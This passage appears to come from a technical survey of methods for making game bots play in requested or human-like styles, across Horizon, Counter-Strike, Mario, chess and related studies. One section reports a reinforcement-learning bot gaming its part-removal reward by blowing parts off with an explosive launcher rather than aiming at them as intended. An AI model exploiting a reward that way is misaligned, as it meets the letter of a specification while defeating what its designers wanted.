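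Training on 18 styles would normally need a lot of play in each. The researchers reduced the amount needed by relabelling past experience. The training program stores moments from earlier fights, each with the situation, the action and what happened next. Whenever it reuses a moment, it also draws four new sets of style weights and recalculates the style reward for each set.

For example, suppose Aloy hits a machine with an arrow while the active style is melee. The shot earns no style reward, but it would have earned one if the active style had been that bow, and the damage would have been the same. The program can therefore learn about both styles from one shot. Without this relabelling, the win rate and adherence to the requested style both fell sharply against the two hardest enemies.

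The designers still had to choose the range of each weight, and these ranges show that a raw weight is a poor guide to behaviour. The maximum was 0.3 for the Skykiller, a launcher with explosive ammunition, and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster. Both weights multiply the damage done with the weapon, so the designers allowed a reward per point of damage 100 times higher for the Boltblaster.

### How well the bot followed requests

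The researchers ran the whole training process five times. They then tested each of the five bots in 20 styles against 19 kinds of machine at three locations, with ten fights per combination, for a total of 57,000 fights. For most styles, they set the active weight to about 95% of its maximum.

They measured adherence with a style score between 0 and 1. For most styles, the score is the share of the bot's damage that came from the requested source. For the part-removal styles, it is the share of the machine's parts of the requested type that the bot removed. Requests for a particular weapon scored between 0.98 and 1.00, traps 0.98 and melee 0.90. Five of the elemental styles scored between 0.73 and 0.85, but plasma scored only 0.48 and shock 0.41.

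A low score can still mean a large change in behaviour. The shock score counts only damage to stunned machines, and the bot must first attack a machine to stun it. When asked for the shock style, the bot did an average of 888 points of damage to stunned machines, compared with 215 in the default style.

The bot could also change style during a fight, although its style had stayed fixed throughout each training fight. After a request for a new weapon, the bot took an average of 3.5 actions, or about 0.7 seconds, to select it. In 16 tests, the request combined a weapon or trap with a type of elemental ammunition, and the bot had almost never encountered such pairs in training. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage of its group in 15 of these tests, and the requested element did so in 12.

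### The price of a style

The default bot won almost every fight. Some styles barely lowered its win rate, and it still won 97% of fights when discouraged from using the Skykiller. With the melee style, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40% as the style's weight rose. In the main test, with the weight at about 95% of its maximum, the melee bot won 83% of fights on average, so the 40% figure presumably comes from a different selection of fights. A designer can plot win rate against weight to decide how much winning to give up for a purer style.

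In *Gran Turismo 7*, the bot could drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop if it saved tyres or fuel as much as possible, but each lap was two to three seconds slower. That might be worthwhile in a long race, because pit stops take time too.

The racing bot's aggressiveness depended on a distance instead of a weight. The policy received two margins, up to two metres lengthwise and one metre sideways, and lost reward whenever another car was within them. With smaller sideways margins, it gained more places when chasing, defended its position better when leading and won more often, but had more collisions.

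A bot with many styles might also be worse at each one than a specialist. Capobianco and colleagues chose five styles in which the general bot had a fairly low win rate or style score, and trained specialists for them.

| Style | Style score, general bot | Style score, specialist | Win rate, general bot | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
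| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In the top three rows, the specialist's win rate was three percentage points higher than the general bot's, and it followed the style at least as well. For canisters, the general bot won more often and followed the style better. The researchers suggest that practising other styles helped it explore the game and learn more useful features of it.

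Shock is harder to judge because the specialist did more of the requested damage but lost 29% of its fights, while the general bot lost 1%. A studio might prefer the specialist as a convincing shock fighter but would prefer the general bot as a reliable teammate. To find out which had learned more, the researchers would have to adjust the specialist's weight until both bots won equally often, then compare their style scores.

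### Parts that the bot blew up

When asked to remove parts, the bot removed about twice as many as in other styles. It mainly used the Skykiller, because one explosion could remove several parts and the reward counted destroyed parts as well as those that came off whole. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude.

Someone who asks for canisters to be removed probably imagines a player aiming at them, but the reward specified only the result, and the bot found a quicker way to get it. The style score could not show the problem because it counted removed parts the same way the reward did. The researchers noticed the problem by looking at how the bot fought.

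A designer could fix this by rewarding only parts that come off whole. Combining a positive weight for removing parts with a negative weight for the Skykiller might also work, since the bot had learned to respond to both, but the tests of combined styles did not include that pair.

The reward for removing parts had another side effect. Removing a part of the requested type earned the same reward as dealing 1,000 points of damage to such parts, but the weakest machine, the Burrower, has only 95 points of health. The bot failed to finish 57 of 1,140 fights against the Burrower within 20 minutes. The researchers think the bot was chasing the machine around, looking for the perfect shot.

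Even a high style score left much of the bot's play unspecified. The five training runs with the same rewards produced bots that favoured different weapons when asked for the same elemental style. All five followed the request, but a player might well say they had different styles.

The researchers watched videos of the bot to interpret its behaviour, but they scored adherence only from the game's records of damage and parts. They report no study in which other people judged the styles. The scores therefore show that the bot used the spear when asked to, but not whether a viewer would say it fought like a player who enjoys close combat.

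### Targets in place of weights

A weight rewards the bot for doing more or less of something but doesn't set an amount. This can push the bot to extremes, as the painting showed. A designer can instead set a target, such as two shots per turn, and reward the bot for getting closer to it.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, set such targets relative to real players. They needed only totals for each game, such as the number of shots, which studios usually record anyway. Twenty-five people played a version of the tactical shooter, and the researchers used seven of its levels for training and kept two for testing. For each of five measures they expressed a target as

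z = (value − players' average on that level) / players' standard deviation on that level.

If people average 2 shots per turn on one level with a standard deviation of 0.5, then z = 1 means 2.5 shots. On a level where they average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, z = 1 means 4 shots. So z = 1 describes someone who shoots more than most people on any level. A playtesting bot set to z = 1 can show how such a player would probably do on a level that nobody has tried.

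On the two new levels, the players' win rate rose from 88% to 95% and the bot's rose from 68% to 74%. The bot's win rate correctly predicted that the levels would be easier, but not how often people would win. The players in the sample never lost a game, while the bot lost about a fifth of its games. Its reward was only for matching the five measures, not for winning.

The researchers also sorted the players into three groups by style. In one group, the win rate fell from 87% to 75% on the new levels, and the win rate of the bot imitating that group fell from 67% to 52%. Both drops are smaller than the margins of error on the new levels, which were 25 percentage points for the players and 20 for the bot, so they are weak evidence that the bot can predict how players will do.

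The match in style also did not carry over well to the new levels. On the training levels, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the bot's play and the players' was 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the earlier bot with adjustable weights. On the new levels, the figures were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.80. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues claim only that the bot has human-like styles as their measures define them, not that its behaviour is human-like.

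*UBCL* (Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning; Cilan and Özgövde, 2026) uses no human data during training. Its bots play a two-against-two game in which players score by collecting coins, collecting diamonds guarded by dangerous characters, or killing opponents. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe a player's style: the shares of the score from coins, diamonds and kills, the total score, the distance from the teammate, and the amount of the map visited.

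At the start of each game, every bot receives a random target b*, a list of six such numbers. As it plays, the program keeps a running list b_t of its actual behaviour. The reward at each step is

r_t = λ × (‖b_{t−1} − b*‖ − ‖b_t − b*‖) / ‖b*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers and λ is 10. The bot gains when it moves closer to the target and loses when it moves away. Dividing by ‖b*‖ gives every target the same maximum reward, so that the bot has no reason to favour extreme styles.

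When the rewards for a whole game are added up, the distances in the middle cancel. Since b starts at zero, the total is

λ × (1 − ‖b_T − b*‖ / ‖b*‖),

where b_T is the behaviour at the end. A bot that finishes at a distance of one fifth of ‖b*‖ earns 8 out of 10, however it got there. In principle it could play in the wrong style for most of the match and correct its totals before the end. Cilan and Özgövde checked for this and found that five of the six measures settled early and remained stable. The total score approached its target gradually, as it must.

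The bot matched the three score shares most accurately. It tended to move around the map more than requested, perhaps because some of the low targets were impossible to reach. Its largest errors were in the distance from its teammate, which depends on both players. If one bot is supposed to stay close and its partner is supposed to keep away, at least one must fail.

Cilan and Özgövde also built their own version of the bot with adjustable weights and plotted the styles that the two methods produced over 1,000 games. The weighted bot's styles were mostly near the edges of the plot, while UBCL's also filled the middle. UBCL controlled about six times as many of the plotted players, which would make its coverage look broader but does not explain why the other bot's styles stayed near the edges.

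UBCL can take its target directly from a person's game statistics, so Cilan and Özgövde propose using it to replace players who lose their connection. They leave a study with human players to future work. Van Ham's players did not rate bots with more human-like statistics as more human, which is a reason to run that study before relying on the method. The six numbers also leave out smoothness of movement, which judges of the navigation bots mentioned more often than anything else.

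## Learning from recorded human play

Hand-written style rewards cover only what a designer thinks to measure. Recordings of people playing also contain smooth turns, hesitations and odd habits, so a bot that reproduces them may pick up qualities its designer could not have defined. The dataset then specifies how the bot should play, and the designer has to decide whose play to include and how closely the bot must follow it.

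### Predicting the next action

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict what a person did next in each recorded situation. The bot doesn't have to play the game during training, so the method is fast and takes little compute.

How errors are measured during training affects how a bot plays. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) built a bot for the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. At first they treated each mouse movement as a continuous number and minimised the squared error, so when two paths were open, the bot aimed for a point between them.

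Suppose half the recorded players turn 45 degrees left to get round a pillar and half turn 45 degrees right. If the bot turns x degrees, its average squared error is

½(x − 45)² + ½(x + 45)² = x² + 2025,

which is smallest at x = 0. The bot therefore walks straight into the pillar, which no player did. Pearce and Zhu solved this by dividing mouse movement into 19 horizontal and 13 vertical steps. The network could then give a high probability to both turns and a low one to everything in between.

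### How small errors grow

In the toy game with the guard and the painting, suppose that on 2% of its turns a cloned bot makes a move no person would make. In a 14-turn game, the chance of at least one such move is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. That move might put the bot on a square beside the guard where no recorded player ever stood. With no example of what to do there, the bot is more likely to get its next move wrong, which may take it even further from anything a person did. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the bot meets.

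Errors have many more chances to accumulate in a shooter. Pearce and Zhu's bot acted 16 times a second, or 9,600 times in ten minutes. About once in that time, it got into a position it could not recover from. It also navigated poorly in a part of the map that people rarely visit.

Cloning can also fail because people usually go on doing what they were already doing. If a player changes direction on one step in twenty, a network that always repeats the last action is right 95% of the time but never changes direction. Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, avoided this by giving their network only the present state of the game. When they added earlier states, the bots' positions and the places where they made kills became less like those of people. However, expert viewers noticed the bots rechecking areas they had already cleared,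 probably because the network had no record of the past.

### Two Counter-Strike bots

Pearce and Zhu collected 95 hours of play by joining public servers as spectators. The recordings showed the screen but not which keys players pressed, so a program inferred the actions from changes in variables such as position and ammunition. After training a bot to imitate this play, the researchers trained it further on 3.3 hours of play by one player ranked in the top 10%. They tested it in deathmatch, a mode in which players score by killing opponents and return to the map after dying.

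| Player | Kills per minute, against medium bots | Kills per death, against medium bots | Kills per minute, against people | Kills per death, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, public recordings only | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Bot, with the strong player's recordings | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Game's own medium bot | 2.41 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Person who rarely plays games | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
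| Casual player | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The final bot played about as well as the casual player, although this comparison is rough because each human score comes from one person. The bot had also picked up habits that no designer would think to reward. It paused halfway through a turn, as players do when the mouse reaches the edge of the mat, and the version trained without the strong player's recordings sometimes shot at chickens. The researchers observed these habits themselves and did not ask outside judges whether the bot seemed human. They also saw the bot forget enemies who had stepped behind cover, which people don't do.

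Durst and colleagues trained a network to imitate only how people move, and used hand-written rules for aiming and firing. The network learned from 123 hours of play by 2,292 professionals on one map. It chose among 97 options: 16 directions, each at three speeds and with or without a jump, plus standing still. It took about half a millisecond per game step on one processor core to move every player, which is fast enough for a commercial game server, whereas Pearce and Zhu's bot needed its own graphics card.

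Fifteen people watched eight rounds of play, each in four versions, and ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of humans. The professionals came first and the cloned bots second. Bots with hand-written movement, which a skilled player had spent months developing, came third, and the game's own bots came last. The cloned bots were rated 16% to 59% higher than the other two kinds of bot.

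The researchers also had each kind of bot play 1,430 rounds against itself and measured how much the results differed from the professionals'. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| What was compared | Cloned movement | Hand-written movement | Game's own bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Places where kills happened | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Time players survived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
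| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The game's own bots matched the professionals best on survival time, yet viewers ranked them last. Durst and colleagues think the cloned bots sometimes lived too long because they played passively. The viewers watched from above and could see through walls. That view is suitable for judging teamwork, but it gives little indication of how the bots would seem to an opponent at eye level, who would also see their aiming, which they had not learned from people.

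### Turning a discriminator into a reward

Adversarial imitation deals with distribution shift by letting the bot play during training. A discriminator, a classifier that separates human play from bot play, gives each situation and action a probability D(s, a) that they came from a person. The bot receives the reward

r = log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)).

The reward is about 2.2 when D is 0.9, zero when D is 0.5 and about −2.2 when D is 0.1. The program trains the bot on this reward, retrains the discriminator on the bot's new play, and repeats. Because the bot also gets a reward in situations it reached by mistake, it can learn to return to situations people encounter.

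Let h be how often a situation and action occur together in human play, and b how often they occur together in the bot's. With equal amounts of both kinds of play, a perfect discriminator gives D = h / (h + b), and the reward becomes log(h / b). Unlike a fixed bonus, this reward falls as b rises.

Suppose 30% of people stop at the painting. If the bot stops in 5% of its games, the reward for stopping is log 6, or about 1.8. If it stops in 60%, the reward is about −0.7. The reward is zero at 30%, so training pushes the bot towards the human frequency, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for stopping.

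In practice the discriminator is imperfect, and the bot has to play a very large number of games. Pearce and Zhu chose cloning partly because they could not run *Counter-Strike* fast enough, or in enough copies, for methods that learn by playing.

### Mario as runner, killer and collector

Arimura, Li and Togelius combined style rewards with adversarial imitation in *Stack more levels*. They first trained three *Super Mario Bros.* bots by reinforcement learning. Each earned 1 point for every new stretch of 16 tiles it reached and 5 points for finishing the level. Rewarding progress per stretch rather than per step left the bots free to take detours.

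The runner received no other rewards, so it had no incentive to stray. The collector earned 2.5 for each coin, mushroom or fire flower, and the killer earned 2.5 for each enemy. Two kills were worth as much as finishing the level. Because enemies can reappear, the researchers capped the number of kills that counted in each stretch so that the killer couldn't keep earning points by staying in one place.

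The bots became competent mainly by training on many different levels. On 1,000 levels they had never seen, the runner's win rate rose from 9.1% after training on 100 levels to 64.8% after training on 50,000, and the collector's rose from 20.2% to 85.5%. The killer's win rate peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000. The total amount of training was fixed, so more levels meant less practice on each. The researchers suggest that fighting takes more practice than running or collecting. A level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, so these figures are higher than the chance of winning on a single attempt.

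The researchers then trained the bots further on human play, with the reward

r = r_style + λ × r_imitation,

where r_imitation is the discriminator's reward. They set λ separately for each style by searching for the value that gave the best agreement with human actions. For comparison, they also trained bots by imitation alone. The recordings came from a pool of 220 human runs. For each style, the researchers picked 50 that fitted it: short runs for the runner, runs with many kills for the killer, and runs with many coins for the collector. They kept 95 runs for testing and measured how often each bot's most likely action was the one the person took.

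| Training | Runner | Killer | Collector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rewards only | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Imitation only | 0.355 | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| Style rewards, then both | 0.387 | 0.192 | 0.393 | 0.324 |

A bot picking at random from 67 actions would average 0.015. Mario has far fewer useful button combinations, so the reward-trained bots must have consistently preferred different buttons from the ones people press.

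Imitation alone gave the best agreement but did not produce three distinct styles. The researchers attribute this to overlap in the recordings. Only 125 different runs filled the 150 places, because a run with many kills could also have many coins. The killer and collector discriminators therefore learned from much the same play, and neither reward included anything for kills, coins or winning.

The combined bots started with a style and kept receiving rewards for it. The killer's ratio of kills to enemies initially present rose from 0.853 to 1.109; it can exceed 1 because enemies reappear. The collector's share of the coins rose from 0.565 to 0.915.

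The researchers do not explain why the killer gained so little agreement. Imitation alone reached 0.416 with the same recordings, so the recordings were not the obstacle. A low imitation weight was not the cause either, since the killer's λ of 2.9 was the highest of the three. The most likely explanation is that, with a reward for kills, the bot earned more by fighting in its own way than by pressing the buttons a person would. The killer may also have started with habits too different from human play to unlearn. Repeating the second stage without the reward for kills would help distinguish between these explanations.

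Exact agreement is also a harsh measure. If a person jumps over a gap and the bot would have jumped a few frames later, both may land safely, but the frames in between count against the bot. The same happens if the bot goes over an enemy that the person went under. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may give too little credit to different but plausible actions. They claim human-likeness only for single actions and did not ask anyone to watch the bots.

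### Building play from human sequences

Adversarial imitation rewards the bot for acting like a person but still lets it take any action. A stricter method limits which actions it can take. Guo and colleagues used this method for a simulated robot hand in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*.

Each task had 25 human demonstrations. About a tenth were kept for testing, and the rest were cut into overlapping sequences of nine actions. A network compressed these into a short numbered list of typical sequences. During reinforcement learning, the policy chooses a number from the list, a second network turns that number and the current situation into nine actions, and the hand carries out all nine before the policy chooses again. The policy learns from the task reward which sequence to use, but every sequence on the list comes from human movement.

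The researchers added this restriction to three existing learning algorithms. The table gives averages over four tasks. A similarity of 1 means the program's movements are as close to the human demonstrations as the demonstrations are to one another, and 0 means the program's movements are no closer to the demonstrations than random movements are.

| Algorithm | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Similarity, unrestricted | Similarity, restricted |
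|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| SAC | 0.19 | 0.28 | −0.49 | 0.56 |
| RLPD | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The two weaker algorithms succeeded more often, probably because using human sequences greatly reduced fruitless trial and error. The strongest, RLPD, succeeded less often, mostly at hammering, where its success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.56. Without the restriction, RLPD could use methods that no person would. It opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one evaluator complained that it was "glitching its hand through the door handle".

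Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, recovered about half of that loss. They sorted the sequences first into many fine groups and then into fewer broad ones, and the success rate with RLPD rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Their 22 evaluators mistook the program for a person in 43% of pairs, compared with 39% in the earlier study, but the evaluators were different people and the four-point gap could easily be chance.

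Neither study used a video game. Guo and colleagues suggest that the method could slow down strategy game bots that act inhumanly fast, without a designer having to set a delay. But a character in a shooter could react too slowly, because it could not respond to an ambush until it had finished its nine actions.

### Requesting a style from fixed recordings

The Mario study had to sort whole runs by style, although a player may fight in one part of a level and collect coins in the next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) labels much shorter stretches. A designer writes a small program that labels each step, for example as "slow" or "fast", based on the moments around it. The bot then learns from the recordings alone and takes the requested label as an input.

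No single recording may show all of the behavior a designer asks for. One recording might show a character speeding up from slow to medium, and another from medium to fast. Plain cloning then has no example of going from slow to fast to copy. Petitbois and colleagues instead estimate how much each recorded action helps the bot reach the requested style later on, which lets the bot combine the two recordings.

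They also wanted the bot to do its task well without abandoning the style. For each recorded action they calculate two advantages, which measure how much better it is than the usual action in that situation: A_style for the requested style and A_task for the task. The bot copies actions with a high score on

A_style + σ(A_style) × A_task, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ gives an action's task advantage less weight the more the action harms the style. Suppose an action helps the task by 3 but harms the style by 2. Adding the two gives +1, so the bot would tend to copy the action. With σ, the task advantage is multiplied by σ(−2), or about 0.12, and the score is −2 + 0.12 × 3 = −1.64, so the bot tends to avoid the action. An action that helps the style by 2 keeps 88% of its task advantage.

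In the hardest test, where a simulated human body started lying down, the method produced the requested style 83.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best earlier method. Adding the gated task advantage improved task scores in nearly every test with little or no loss of style.

Petitbois and Portelas work at Ubisoft, but they tested their method on simulated bodies and a program that draws circles, using recordings of scripted or trained agents. People's play is less tidy, so the results show only that the method can separate styles when the data contain clear ones. Each style must also be one that a short program can recognise.

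### Whose play the bot copies

More recordings do not always make a better bot. Pearce and Zhu's bot played better when trained only on the 28% of their data in which players carried one particular rifle than when trained on all 95 hours. Players with sniper rifles move less and aim differently, and the researchers think that including their play in the training data made the bot worse with the other rifle.

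Choosing a single player to imitate has a different drawback. Pearce and Zhu compared where players spent their time on the map, using a distance score in which lower values mean a closer match.

| Bot | Distance from public players | Distance from the strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on public recordings | 0.447 | 0.533 |
| Trained further on the strong player | 0.941 | 0.349 |
| Game's own bot | 0.624 | 0.643 |

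The further training made the bot a much better copy of one strong player, but left it less like the public players than the game's own bot was. The strong player was even further from the public players, at 0.977. Some of that gap may be because the strong player recorded part of the data against bots. Still, a studio could call the same bot more or less human-like depending on which people it compared it with.

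Both *Counter-Strike* datasets are also skewed towards skilled players. Pearce and Zhu's program followed whichever player was doing best on the server, and Durst and colleagues used only recordings of professionals. Such recordings suit a practice partner for good players, but a bot that fills an empty slot in a beginners' match would need recordings of beginners.

Cleaning the data can also remove human behaviour. Pearce and Zhu deleted periods when players stood still, but such pauses helped distinguish people from bots in the Mario contest.

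Durst and colleagues' method needs new recordings for every map, which are hard to get before a game's release. Pearce and Zhu's bot scored between 0.19 and 0.46 kills a minute on three maps that were not in its training data, and between 0.71 and 1.04 after training on ten minutes of recordings from each. A bot already trained on a game can therefore improve considerably on a new map with little additional data.

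Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, tested whether training on many games helps a network learn a new one. They trained a network to imitate the play in 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games, all of it showing the player's controller on screen. They then trained it further on a game they had held back and compared it with a network trained only on that game. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the pretrained network completed 52% more combat tasks and 25% more navigation tasks, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game. Before release, a studio most needs to test the mechanics specific to its game, and 30 hours of recordings is still a lot for a small team to produce.

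### General game agents and the missing measurement

*NitroGen* is trained entirely on human play, but Magne and colleagues measured only whether it completed tasks. They also discarded stretches of video in which players were inactive more than half the time, because the network did nothing too often when trained on them. Discarding them is sensible for an agent that has to finish tasks, but it makes the dataset a poor record of how often people pause.

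*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and learned mostly from human play before further training by reinforcement learning. Human raters watched videos of the agent and judged whether it had done what it was told, not whether its play looked human. Its success rates came close to those of people.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that defining and measuring human-likeness is arguably more important than the choice of imitation technique. For example, human players in the *SIMA 2* tests often ran out of time, partly because they were not paying attention at the start or fumbled with the controls. Those lapses count as failures in a success rate, but a test of human-likeness would check whether the agent had them too.

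## Trading strength against resemblance in chess, Go and Diplomacy

In chess, researchers can measure a program's strength and its resemblance to people on the same positions. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a website that records every move and rates each player. Researchers can measure resemblance by how often the program picks the move the person played, and strength by rating or win rate.

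A difference in ratings predicts the result of a game. In the Elo system, from which Lichess's ratings descend, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Beginners on Lichess are often rated below 1000, the average is around 1500, and the best players are above 3000.

### Weakened engines and weaker people

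Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes the engine play like a weaker person. They took about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

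"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tests the engine Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15 and Leela, an open-source program that learns by playing itself, at several stages of its training. It also introduces Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained by behavioural cloning on 12 million games from one rating band. Maia does no search and plays the move its network gives the highest probability.

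| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating band where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

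Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The version that searched deepest was generally the best Stockfish predictor even for fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level of those whose games it was trained on.

This is probably because engines and people make different mistakes. A shallow search checks every reply within its depth limit but misses anything just beyond it. A beginner can overlook an immediate threat but usually has some reason for a move. One player rated 1139 complained that weakened Stockfish makes bizarre moves, and that a novice might miss an attack on the queen but would never give it up for nothing. A deep search avoids such moves and also makes the many obvious good moves that weak players find, such as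 recapturing a piece.

### One network for every rating

Maia uses a separate network for each of nine rating levels, so its predictions can change erratically from one level to the next. It may predict that players at one level will play a position correctly, that slightly better players will blunder, and that even better players will play it correctly. This makes Maia a poor basis for a teaching bot, which has to predict what a pupil is likely to learn next.

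*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating altered it at most 6%.

Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves on average, almost two percentage points more than the best single Maia network. But a studio using the original Maia would choose the network closest to each player's level. Picking the best of three Maia networks for each of the three skill groups in the test reduces Maia-2's lead to about 0.8 points.

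Both programs need the player's rating, which a bot may not have when it plays a stranger. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a program that estimates the rating from the moves. After eight moves by each side, the program identified the player's skill group, out of seven, at most 31.7% of the time.

### Allie and its live opponents

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, wanted a bot that also takes time over its moves and resigns as people do. Their program, Allie, processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. It learned from 91 million games of blitz, a fast form of chess, to predict the next move (counting resignation as a move), how long the player would think, and who would win.

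Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of those where the player kept playing.

Allie can also search. It simulates continuations with its own predictions of human moves and results, so it needs no outside engine. In the adaptive version, the number of simulations is

N = c × t, rounded down,

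where t is the number of seconds a person would probably think and c is a constant. A position that would take a person twice as long therefore gets twice as much search. Zhang and colleagues set c so that the average was 50 simulations per move, and compared this version with one that always ran 50.

They then put the bots on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. The researchers calculated each bot's performance rating against each group of opponents. A bot that matches its opponents should perform at their level.

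| Bot | Average gap from opponents' rating | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie used its opponent's rating to set its level of play, but it was weaker than expert opponents. Adaptive search raised its performance against 2500-rated players by 392 rating points, equivalent to scoring about 90% against the version without search. The share of human moves it matched, however, rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

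Move accuracy is a poor measure of whether a bot has the right strength. One blunder in 50 moves can lose a game but lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. A studio that wants a bot to play like a person of a certain level needs to check the bot's game results as well as its moves.

### The newest predictor

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which processes the board as 64 squares and adjusts how strongly it relates them to one another depending on the position. It also receives the seven previous positions, because earlier moves help show what a player is planning. The researchers compared it with other programs on the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues had used.

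| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

People vary their own moves, so the limit is below 100%, but nobody knows exactly where it lies.

The same network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and strength need not be opposing goals. Their results support this for network design, but they trained Maia-3 on human games and the Leela network on engine games, so it remains open whether one bot can pursue both goals at once.

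### Adding search while staying close to human play

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a small search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 points worse. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that this effect depends on the search settings. (Athul Paul Jacob, who led this work, is not the Jacob who interviewed developers.) They let the search look for better moves but penalized it for departing from human play.

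Let τ(a) be the probability that a person plays action a, as estimated by a network trained on human games, and let Q(a) be the value the search gives that action. The bot's policy π should maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence of π from τ, with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the bot copies the human policy exactly. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

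The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must therefore bring no gain, which means that the derivative with respect to each π(a) has the same value μ:

Q(a) − λ log[π(a) / τ(a)] − λ = μ.

Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), multiplied by a constant that is the same for every action. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

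π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80% of the time, so τ = (0.8, 0.2), but only the second has any value, so Q = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40.

| λ | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |
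| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The size of the advantage matters too. With λ = 0.2 but an advantage of only 0.05, the second action's probability rises from 0.20 to just 0.24. The bot therefore corrects serious mistakes but mostly keeps human preferences between moves of similar value. It never plays a move that has zero probability under the human policy, however good the move is.

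### The measured trade-off

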